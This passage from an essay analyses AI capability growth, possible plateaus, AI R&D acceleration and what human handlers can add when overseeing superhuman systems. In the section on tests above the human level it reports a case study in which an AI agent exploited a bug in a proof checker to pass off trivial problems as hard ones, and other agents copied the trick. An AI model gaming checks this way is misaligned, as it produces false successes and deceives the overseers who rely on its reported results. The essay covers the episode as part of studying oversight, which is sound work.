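If compute grew tenfold every year for ten years, the score would reach 200 in the logarithmic case and a trillion in the proportional one. Neither formula has a ceiling. But in the logarithmic case each extra 10 points takes ten times as much compute as the last, so progress would become very slow once compute became hard to add.

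The evidence fits both formulas, depending on the measure of progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, calculates that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.5 months, or grows about tenfold a year. That matches the growth in effective compute, as in the proportional case. But the number of doublings grows at a steady rate, as in the logarithmic case. The post also plots a possible slowdown to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. The latest reported doubling time, about 3.6 months, shows no sign of that slowdown, though the tasks cover little besides coding.

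Progress looks much slower when measured by prediction error. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. A tenfold increase in compute therefore removes only 11% of the error, and halving the error takes a million times as much compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that GPT-4 used 100,000 to a million times as much effective compute as GPT-2, so if Kaplan's formula held throughout, the error fell by only about half between them. Yet over the same period the models went from writing grammatical nonsense to answering sophisticated questions about science and law. A system's abilities can therefore improve greatly while its error curve looks nearly flat.

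### Curves that approach a limit

Ability could also rise ever more slowly towards a level it never reaches. Arle's Asymptotic Intelligence Thesis (2025) takes its name from this kind of curve. One reason to think this level is near human ability is that language models learn mainly from human writing. A model that predicted human text perfectly would reproduce people's mistakes along with their knowledge.

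But predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose someone multiplies two large prime numbers and writes down the product followed by the primes. The writer only has to multiply, but a model predicting the primes from the product has to factor it, which is so hard for very large numbers that some encryption relies on it. Reinforcement learning isn't tied to human examples, because it strengthens whatever works. The argument that human data limits AI therefore applies to systems that only imitate people, and the best current systems do more than that.

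A flattening curve also gives little indication of where it will level off. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, and a small error in measuring the bend greatly changes the predicted height. To show that a limit lies near the human level, someone would have to explain what causes it.

### Running out of text

The most familiar reason progress could level off is a shortage of data. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so a run with four times the computing power can have twice as many parameters and twice as much text. The computing power used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year. If developers continued at that rate and divided the increase evenly between parameters and text, they would need about a thousand times as much text in ten years, and the need would grow faster than people write new text.

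Models can write their own training text, but a model that simply trains on its own output stops improving and may get worse. Training works better if the model first improves that output. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess without studying any human games. Its neural network suggested promising moves, a search looked ahead to see which turned out well, and training adjusted the network to suggest those moves straight away. The next search started from better suggestions. A language model can do something similar by reasoning about a problem at length and then learning to reach the answer directly.

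Training AI on data it generates itself requires some way to tell a better answer from a worse one. The rules of chess determine who won, but no comparable rules determine whether a business plan is good. A shortage of data may therefore hold AI back most in the kinds of work where it already depends on human handlers. Genewein and colleagues suggest simulations and records of agents at work as other sources of data, and think the shortage is more likely to slow progress than to stop it.

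### Research that gets harder

As a field matures, its easy discoveries run out. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

Chollet relied on the same pattern when he argued in 2017 against an intelligence explosion. He argued that science already improves itself, because its discoveries give researchers better tools, yet it advances at a steady pace. The number of researchers doubles every 15 to 20 years and their computers keep getting faster, but he judged that physics progressed no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. He thought this was because each advance makes the next one harder, and bigger fields spend more of their time on training and communication. He expected a self-improving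 AI to face the same difficulties.

Unlike progress in physics, which hardly changes the brains of physicists, progress in AI research produces better AI researchers. It also takes more than 20 years to raise and train a new physicist. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. If its budget didn't grow, this would take just under two years.

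More researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so the outcome depends on how fast the work gets harder. Suppose research needs only thinking, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers, and the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the first ten take less than four years in total, which is an intelligence explosion. If each requires three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the first ten take 113 years, which is close to a plateau.

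Moore's law looks more like the first case. The number of researchers grew eighteenfold over roughly 20 doublings, so each doubling took only about 15% more work than the last. Nobody knows whether the work needed to improve AI algorithms will grow as slowly. Chip designers and AI researchers also need more than time to think.

### Waiting for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so a million digital researchers would compete for the same chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a standard economic formula to work out how much extra labour would help. If labour, *L*, and the computing power available for experiments, *E*, matter about equally, then

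$$\text{speed of research} \propto \sqrt{L\,E}$$

With the same computing power, four times the labour doubles the speed of research, and a hundred times the labour makes it ten times as fast. Extra labour is less valuable because experiments are in short supply, but it always speeds up research to some extent.

That may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. If a team spends half its time waiting for results that can't be sped up, even infinitely fast thinking would only double its speed. How much experiments limit progress probably varies by field. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, and particle physics and drug development much less, because experiments in those two fields are slow or expensive.

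### Tests above the human level

Developers also need a way to tell whether a new system is better than the old one. They can't use experts' answers to grade a system that knows more than the experts, just as no one could use the chess engine Rybka to grade a stronger player. And the harder agents work to raise a score, the more likely they are to cheat.

Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some of the other agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not punish the cheats. If a developer had trained the next model on these false successes, it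 would have learned to cheat.

AI systems can compete against each other without a human judge, which is how chess programs kept improving long after they had passed every grandmaster. AIs can also set one another problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find. But each method tests a particular skill, and measuring general intelligence above the human level is still an unsolved problem. Genewein and colleagues suggest using scientific progress itself as the test. Such progress would be hard to fake, but a developer might wait years for the result.

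### Whether machines can form new concepts

The "abstraction barrier" would limit single systems more directly. Alexander Lerchner, who worked on the DeepMind report, proposes that AI trained on human concepts can combine them but cannot form fundamentally new ones. He argues that forming new concepts takes an agent that has experiences and can connect symbols to physical reality. If he is right, a single AI might surpass people only in speed and memory.

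The report illustrates the idea with a thought experiment about a model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it restricted to what people knew before Newton. The text would include no calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. According to the report, the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

It probably couldn't, but neither could anyone alive in 1650. People needed more than two centuries of further observations, so a fairer test would ask for a smaller step. By 1619 astronomers knew that the square of a planet's year, *T*, is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun, *r*. An object that moves in a circle at speed *v* accelerates towards the centre at a rate of *v*²/*r*. Since a planet covers a distance of 2π*r* in a year, its acceleration is

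$$\frac{v^2}{r}=\frac{4\pi^2 r}{T^2}\propto\frac{r}{r^3}=\frac{1}{r^2}$$

The algebra showing that the Sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance is easy, but people in 1619 lacked the idea that a planet circling at a constant speed is accelerating. A current model could do the algebra in a moment, but it's much less clear that it could have come up with the idea.

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 only partly answer this question. AI proved things that experts had failed to prove, even though the experts had the same concepts available. Besides the results described earlier, Genewein and colleagues mention a formal proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. These proofs are strong evidence that training on human text does not confine AI to what people have already worked out.

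But people had posed these questions and defined the terms used in them. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis could have come from search, since a short proof soon followed. The proof of the unique games conjecture is very hard to read, but that doesn't mean it contains a new concept.

Mathematicians also build nearly all their new concepts out of old ones, so combining concepts is hard to distinguish from inventing them. If mathematicians start using ideas from the AI proofs to solve unrelated problems, that will be good evidence that AI can form useful concepts. But the models will have worked only with symbols, so the proofs won't show whether a machine could get the concept of acceleration from watching things move.

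AlphaZero is a better counterexample to the claim that a machine's concepts must come from people. DeepMind researchers extracted ideas from its play that were missing from human games, and four grandmasters got better at related puzzles after studying examples. But AlphaZero was given the rules of chess, whereas a physicist has to discover the laws of nature.

### Many copies of one system

Even if the barrier is real and no single AI ever gets past the level of a good professional, developers could still run more of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AIs developers can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because hardware growth multiplies it by 2.5 and more efficient models multiply it by 10. At that rate, a thousand AI workers would become nearly 16 million in three years. If efficiency stalled along with ability, the number would grow only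 about 2.5-fold a year.

Chollet argued that no human brain has ever designed anything more intelligent than itself, and that inventions come from civilisation as a whole. That is a reason to doubt that one AI working alone would set off an intelligence explosion. But millions of AIs would be more like a civilisation than a brain, so the argument is a much weaker reason to expect a limit on what they could do together.

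AI systems could also work together more easily than people. In a large company, information passes through layers of managers and loses detail at each one, while an AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly. Genewein and colleagues think groups of AI systems could reach superintelligence without any member being a genius, though the researchers are unsure for which kinds of task.

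Copies help most when a problem needs many attempts. If each attempt has one chance in a thousand of success, at least one of 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly succeed. But if the solution needs an idea that no copy can have, the chance is zero however many try. Attempts by copies of one model are also far from independent, since even different models tend to fail the same questions. Human groups benefit from members with different knowledge and habits, but it is not yet known whether copies with different instructions can provide the same variety. A group also has to recognise the right answer when a member finds it. A plateau in single systems would therefore matter less in mathematics or software, where machines can divide up the work and check the results, than in a field where progress depends on one new idea.

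### Evidence on acceleration

Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up, which suggests that these obstacles are not yet causing an overall slowdown at the leading developers. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

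The main evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that applies to the extra 0.9 in the main estimate, AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level. It has done so mostly by assisting people, since it cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

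METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Outsiders are least able to check the finding about bottlenecks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

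A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI had sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Algorithms are only one source of growth in effective compute. On the DeepMind figures, algorithms would have to improve about three times as fast to double the overall rate by themselves, which would take roughly ten times as much labour by the square-root formula. Cotra also estimates about tenfold, after allowing for easy discoveries running out faster, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. Such reports can be badly wrong. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

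Cotra warns that acceleration could compound very quickly as better AI speeds up the work on its successors. But by the same reasoning, the acceleration could also fade. Faster progress uses up easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to become more and more helpful just to maintain the new pace. If its help stopped growing, progress would slow again.

Anthropic expects the acceleration to continue. The company said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk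 of catastrophe from them was low.

Google DeepMind's evidence shows neither a slowdown nor a clear acceleration. In October, Google reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. Decrypt reported that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that the lab credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term includes AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors.

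Both statements could be true. The share of code changes in which AI did at least about three quarters of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, but faster coding doesn't speed up research much if people are still waiting for experiments or deciding what to try. And if research gets harder every year, a lab may need more help from AI just to maintain its old pace, as chipmakers needed 18 times as many researchers to maintain theirs. The October finding is better evidence about speed because it is based on measurements, while the interview remark doesn't show how large a "major factor" is.

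## What a handler adds to a system better than the handler

If AI keeps improving, more handlers will oversee systems that do the work better than they could. These handlers could still correct the system's errors, say what the work should achieve, and take responsibility for the result. Better systems make fewer errors, so correcting them has to become less valuable. Setting goals and taking responsibility needn't become less valuable, because neither depends on the handler being better at the work.

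### When checking helps

Suppose a system gives the right answer with probability *a*. A handler reviews every answer, fixes a share *d* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *f* of the right ones. The pair is then right with probability

$$a(1-f)+(1-a)\,d$$

This is higher than *a* only if the handler fixes more answers than she spoils, which means that

$$\frac{f}{d}<\frac{1-a}{a}$$

A system that is right 90% of the time makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers. A handler who fixes half of them gains 50 right answers, but she loses that gain if she also makes 50 of the 900 right answers wrong, or 5.6%. If the system is right 99% of the time, fixing half the errors gains only five answers, and she loses that gain by making five of the 990 right answers wrong, or 0.5%.

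| System's accuracy | Most the handler can add by fixing half the errors | Share of right answers she can spoil before the pair does worse |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | 33% |
| 90% | 5 points | 5.6% |
| 99% | 0.5 points | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 points | 0.05% |

A handler who can't tell good answers from bad might substitute her own in randomly chosen cases. If she is right with probability *h*, whether or not the system is right, then *f*/*d* equals (1 − *h*)/*h* and the condition reduces to *h* > *a*. So a handler who is worse than the system can help only by picking out the cases where it has probably gone wrong. This is often possible, as when a proofreader who couldn't have written a novel spots a missing word in it.

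The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they rarely are. Suppose a handler reviews an AI agent's bank transfers, and letting a wrong transfer through costs 100 times as much as blocking a right one. The limit on *f*/*d* is then 100 times higher. Even if 99% of the transfers are right, a handler who catches half of the wrong ones can block up to half of the right ones and still save money, before counting her wages.

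She also doesn't need to review every answer. Suppose the same 99% system marks 5% of its answers as doubtful and is right on 85% of those. The marked answers then contain three quarters of its errors. A handler who fixes half of those errors still improves the results if she spoils less than about 9% of the right answers in that group. Good warnings could therefore keep a handler useful for much longer, although the cases that are hard for the system may be hard for her too. The formula also assumes that the handler only sees a finished answer. If she can ask questions and supply missing facts, she may raise *a* itself.

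### Chess teams

Chess is a clean test of error correction, since the rules fix the goal and nobody has to answer for a lost game. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov proposed "Advanced Chess", in which each player consults an engine during the game. He played the first match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998 and drew 3–3. A month earlier, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. The match was short, but a plausible explanation is that the engines caught tactical mistakes that would otherwise have decided games.

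"Freestyle" chess tournaments let people form teams with any computers they liked. Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) quotes Kasparov's account of the 2005 event. It attracted strong grandmasters working with several computers at once, but two American amateurs won. Kasparov thought they won because they managed their engines better, which made up for their weaker chess.

It is less clear how much the teams gained over engines playing alone. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Regan used the engine Stockfish 4 to grade 850 team performances from 2005 to 2008 and almost as many computer performances from the same years. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the same move as Stockfish, but slightly less than their proportional share of the top places for lowest average error. Average error is arguably the more relevant measure, since a player can match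 the engine on most moves and still lose through one blunder.

*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same chess players in conventional, team and engine-only tournaments. It found that AI made traditional chess skill obsolete as a competitive advantage, while new skills in working with machines, such as choosing and tuning engines, became valuable. Those skills did not keep humans useful for long. In a large freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine playing alone finished first and the best team with a human came third. One remaining human job was to decide which engine to trust when two disagreed, but by 2024 a program was making that choice, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

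Chess engines may still make mistakes that people can no longer find. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) built simulated teams from two programs, Maia, which imitates human players, and Leela, a far stronger engine that learned by playing itself. Choosing Maia's move whenever it was better could have improved considerably on Leela's play. But a chess expert could identify only a small share of the positions where Maia's move was better, and extra expertise soon stopped helping.

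Humans kept improving on engines' play for longest in correspondence chess. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he used to win. In one game, engines of the time recommended castling, which leads to an endgame with an extra pawn. Edwards saw that his opponent could then blockade the position and draw, so he moved a rook instead and reached an endgame he could win. The win was too many moves ahead for the engines to see. He later won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. In the 32nd final, Edwards spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make an opponent advance one pawn, a plan too slow for an engine to find, but still only drew the game.

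These results somewhat overstate the handlers' decline, because in a game this close to its ceiling even a better move may not win. People were still contributing to winning teams a decade after engines overtook the world champion in 1997. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) describes a boundary between decisions where a person still improves the result and those where the machine does at least as well alone, and this boundary moves as machines improve. The paper argues that once a machine is far ahead on some decision, a person has ever fewer chances to improve its choice but just as many to spoil it, which is the checking condition in words.

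### Experiments with people and AI

Other kinds of work give a similar result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever partner was better alone. The pairs beat people by 0.46 when people were the better partner, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better.

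Two of the experiments used AI systems of equal accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

By the formula above, people must have spoiled at least 5.5% of the AI's right answers about hotels, even if they fixed none of its errors. If they fixed half of the errors, they spoiled 24% of the right answers, when they could have spoiled only about 18% without doing worse than the AI alone. With the birds, they must have fixed at least 63% of the errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, as the system improves, handlers get worse at choosing when to step in and have less room for error.

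Most of those experiments predate modern language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October run covered 420 papers. Pairs beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they fell 0.35 short of the better partner. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, and they included only peer-reviewed work, which tends to lag behind the latest models. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a job. The studies differed in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, but that explanation is plausible because a person who does a separate part has fewer chances to spoil what the AI got right.

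A serious objection is that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave participants one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included feedback. When the AI explained its answers and participants also got feedback, the pair tended to beat the better partner by about 0.3, though the uncertainty range includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse than the better partner by 0.31. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback.

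A handler who works with one system for years should learn its weak points, so experiments with beginners probably underestimate what experienced handlers can do. But handlers can learn these weak points only if someone finds out the right answers. A weather forecaster gets the answer the next day, while the right answer for a hospital reorganisation may never be known. Lessons about a system's weaknesses also become less useful if the system changes every few months.

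The best counterexample is *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 71%. People who worked with GPT-4o in conversation did better than either. They also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they were doing more than copying its answers. Those who were better at inferring what the AI knew gained more, though they were no better at solving problems by themselves.

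Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment with 1,621 people, in which the AI gave a recommendation and an explanation but people couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The contrast suggests that a handler should take part while the system is working, as well as judge the answer at the end, but it doesn't show how long this will help. A partner could improve on the 29% of questions that GPT-4o got wrong, but would have only 1% to improve on with a system that is right 99% of the time.

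### Doctors with an AI assistant

Doctors are better trained than most participants in these experiments, but they haven't clearly done better with AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use the usual reference sources, and a randomly chosen group could also use a language model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

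So the doctors left most of the available improvement unused, but the scores don't show why. They may have rejected good suggestions, or they may have asked the model poor questions and never seen its best answer. Better training would help more with poor questions than with rejected suggestions.

How the AI presents its advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, found large differences between formats. Standard advice from a model raised physicians' accuracy by 5 points, and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5. Neither gain was statistically significant, though the data are compatible with standard advice adding more than 11 points.

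Microsoft's diagnosis system was right in 83% of cases. A doctor who corrected half of its errors would improve on that accuracy only by changing fewer than about 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. That seems achievable for a specialist who knows the disease, but it would be hard for the generalists in Microsoft's study, who got most of the cases wrong themselves.

### Judging work one could not produce

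Handlers will increasingly have to assess work they couldn't have done. Sometimes this is easy, as when a program checks a proof or an engineer tests whether a bridge design holds its load. When no such test exists, a second AI might help. In a method called debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. Each debater is meant to point out flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed.

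Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges saw only the quotations the debaters chose, with a tool to confirm that they were genuine. Human judges picked the right one of two answers 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question. With a weaker language model as judge, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

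The judges in this experiment could have answered the question themselves if they had read the story. A person who judges a superhuman engineer may have all the documents and still not understand them. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to that situation in 2024, when they had weak models judge debates between stronger ones. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. The results were mixed in tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the judge saw the same material as the debaters.

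Even experts find some work hard to judge. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers compared research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before discussion, their estimated agreement about which of two proposals was better was 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, it was 68% among judgments that the researchers felt strongly confident about. The final test also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

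A rough calculation shows what this implies about accuracy. If two judges are each right with probability *p* and make mistakes independently, they agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 53% corresponds to judges who are right 62% of the time, agreement of 68% to judges who are right 80% of the time, and agreement of 77% to judges who are right 87% of the time. If researchers share the same misconceptions, their true accuracy is lower. The 87% also applies only to pairs that the selection had already made easier. Some of the disagreement was avoidable, since one researcher had misread the proposal. Some concerned whether a technique would work, which nobody could know without trying it.

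The best AI model agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, so people still have an advantage here, though the margin of error is about 10 points. Having better judgment than the experts wouldn't explain a score this low unless the experts share many errors, because under the assumptions above, a perfect judge would still match their labels 87% of the time.

Scoring proposals by their results leads to a different conclusion. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave people and models eight AI research problems. Each participant decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempt's score with less than half the computing time and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% confidence interval for its advantage in computing time is 1.15 to 4.4 times. These problems gave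 quick, measurable feedback, which safety research often doesn't, so the two tests don't contradict each other. They suggest that experts will keep a role as judges longest where results are slow, which is also where their judgment is hardest to check.

### When people add nothing to the score

DeepMind's stricter, "human obsolescence" definition of superintelligence is met when adding a large group of people to a system makes practically no difference to its score for general intelligence. Sensible people could avoid lowering the score by accepting every answer, so the definition requires that they can no longer find errors worth fixing. Genewein and colleagues think this could be a much higher standard than outperforming tens of thousands of experts, because people with good AI tools might keep finding improvements long after the system had surpassed them.

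Their remark that people would still be needed to get worthwhile results is consistent with the score, which leaves out what those people would contribute. Every task in it comes with its own reward, so somebody has already decided what counts as success. A system could therefore earn the highest possible score without deciding whether a town should build a concert hall or a swimming pool.

A machine could take over much of this work too. It might predict from a person's past choices, better than she could, which holiday she would enjoy. It could survey the whole town about the pool. But predicting what people would choose doesn't give it permission to choose for them. A couple may want to name their child themselves, even if a machine could predict which name they would be happiest with in ten years. In such cases, making the choice is part of what people value, so a machine that chooses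 better can't replace them.

If this argument is right, people have a role, but not necessarily much work. One person might direct a year of superhuman research with a single sentence. But stating a wish well can take skill. Someone who asks for a cheaper hospital may not realise until she sees the plan that she also cared about how far patients have to travel. The better the system is at asking about such things in advance, the less skill she needs.

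### Taking responsibility

A person can answer for work that she could not have done, as the owner of an airline answers for its pilots, so this role can survive any improvement in AI. But responsibility affects how people check. Suppose a handler's employer blames her ten times as much for approving a wrong answer as for rejecting a right one. To protect herself, she should reject any answer she thinks has more than a one in eleven chance of being wrong. If the two mistakes are in fact equally harmful, she will reject many answers that the employer would have been better off using. If the employer instead blames her only when she departs from the machine's advice, her safest choice is to approve everything. The pair then does exactly as well as the system alone, and the employer gains only someone to blame.

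## How work would be organised around superhuman AI and human handlers

If people keep the jobs of setting goals and answering for results, most will have to work very differently. Several writers have described what such a world might look like, but they differ on how much of the work people would keep, and therefore on how many handlers there would be.

### Instructions and supervision

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI and specifying its tasks. They compare this to the Industrial Revolution. Most jobs once involved manual labour, but factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and dealing with breakdowns. Writing instructions would also take more time than one might expect, as it does in outsourced software projects.

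Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer these handlers to supervise AI with methods from other kinds of engineering, such as regular audits, monitoring that alerts a person when behaviour looks unusual, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. For example, a hospital might let an AI reschedule appointments without asking anyone, but have it stop automatically if it cancelled more than 50 in an hour. Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring handlers to approve every action would waste most of the benefit of automation, so handlers would either approve actions without checking them or lose out to less careful competitors.

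*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes software engineering as a sandwich whose layers are deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something engineers can answer for. AI has compressed the building stage. As AI takes over some of the decisions too, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move up to more important ones, and they see no ceiling to this process. This last claim is the least convincing part of their argument, because if a machine chose products better than the managers did, the managers would still have the right to choose, but the company would gain nothing from their judgment.

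Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares the future professional to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. He would not delegate everything to AI. In his view, a world where AI owns companies and hires and fires people is already dystopian, even if the AI does what its makers intended.

### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) imagines a large collection of superintelligent services, each with a limited task and limited resources, in place of a single agent that pursues its own goals. For example, a client who wanted a new aircraft would describe it in ordinary language. One system would turn the description into technical specifications, others would generate and simulate designs, and others would look for flaws. The client would then choose from several options with different costs and risks.

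Drexler divides human involvement into participation, guidance and monitoring. Participation means doing one of the steps, so the process has to wait for the person. Guidance means setting objectives and judging results, and monitoring means watching for danger. Neither has to slow the process down, because people can do both from outside it.

He expects machines to take over decisions that need superhuman speed, such as when to launch a defensive missile. People would keep the strategic decisions, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Even a nuclear strategy that calls for immediate retaliation took people years to plan.

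But whoever draws up the options has a lot of influence over the choice. Drexler proposes training AI advisers to find the plan that would work best if the client followed it, without rewarding them for getting the client to agree. This removes the incentive to manipulate. He admits that competition may still favour appealing advice over good advice, as it already does with news.

### Thinking as a commodity

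Genewein and colleagues describe a future they call "Cognitive Industrialization", in which the mental work that today's AI can do becomes a commodity. Customers would buy it cheaply from interchangeable suppliers, as they do steel, even if the best models stopped improving. Since 2023, the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, depending on the estimate. If effective compute grew tenfold a year for a decade, then for each copy of an AI running today, developers could run more copies than there are people. Any task that still needed a person would then slow the economy, and the pressure to automate it would grow.

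| | Normal technology | AI services | Cognitive industrialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goals | Workers and their organisations | Clients and senior decision-makers | Left open, but presumably whoever pays |
| How many systems one person directs | As many as she can understand and supervise | Many, since systems ask for advice only when they need it | As many as she can afford |
| What people never delegate | Accountability and the ownership of companies | Strategy and the oversight of medical research | Left open |

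None of these accounts estimates how many systems one person could direct, but the number would depend mainly on how often each system needs attention. A person can direct at most 20 systems if each needs three minutes an hour, and at most 800 if each needs three minutes in a 40-hour week. In practice, she would tire before reaching these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that the programmer Simon Willison is mentally exhausted by 11 a.m. from supervising coding agents.

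### Why people set the pace

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the other parts allow. Suppose people keep a share *h* of the work and do it at their old speed, while machines do the rest *m* times as fast. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

$$S=\frac{1}{h+\dfrac{1-h}{m}}$$

If people keep a tenth of the work, the job can go at most ten times as fast, because that tenth takes as long as it did before.

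| Share of work left to people | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines 100 times as fast | Instant machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If people keep a tenth of the work and machines do the rest 100 times as fast as people would, making the machines infinitely fast would speed up the whole job by less than 10%. Cutting the human share to 1% would make the job more than five times as fast, which gives employers a strong reason to remove handlers.

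Software already seems to follow this pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased the number of lines of code eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%. By Amdahl's law, we would expect this if writing code had been about a quarter of the work. Narayanan's estimate is about a third, which would have given 41% more releases. The match is only rough, because eight times as many lines may not be eight times as much useful code. We can't work out *h* from Google's report that 88% of code changes still involve a person, because it leaves out how long the person spends on each.

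The limit applies to a single project. A handler who spends a tenth of her former time on each project can run ten at once, and her employer can hire more handlers, so total output can grow far more than tenfold. AI could also shorten the time people spend on each project by writing clear summaries, or lengthen it by producing more to check. Narayanan thinks deciding and delivering may already be taking longer.

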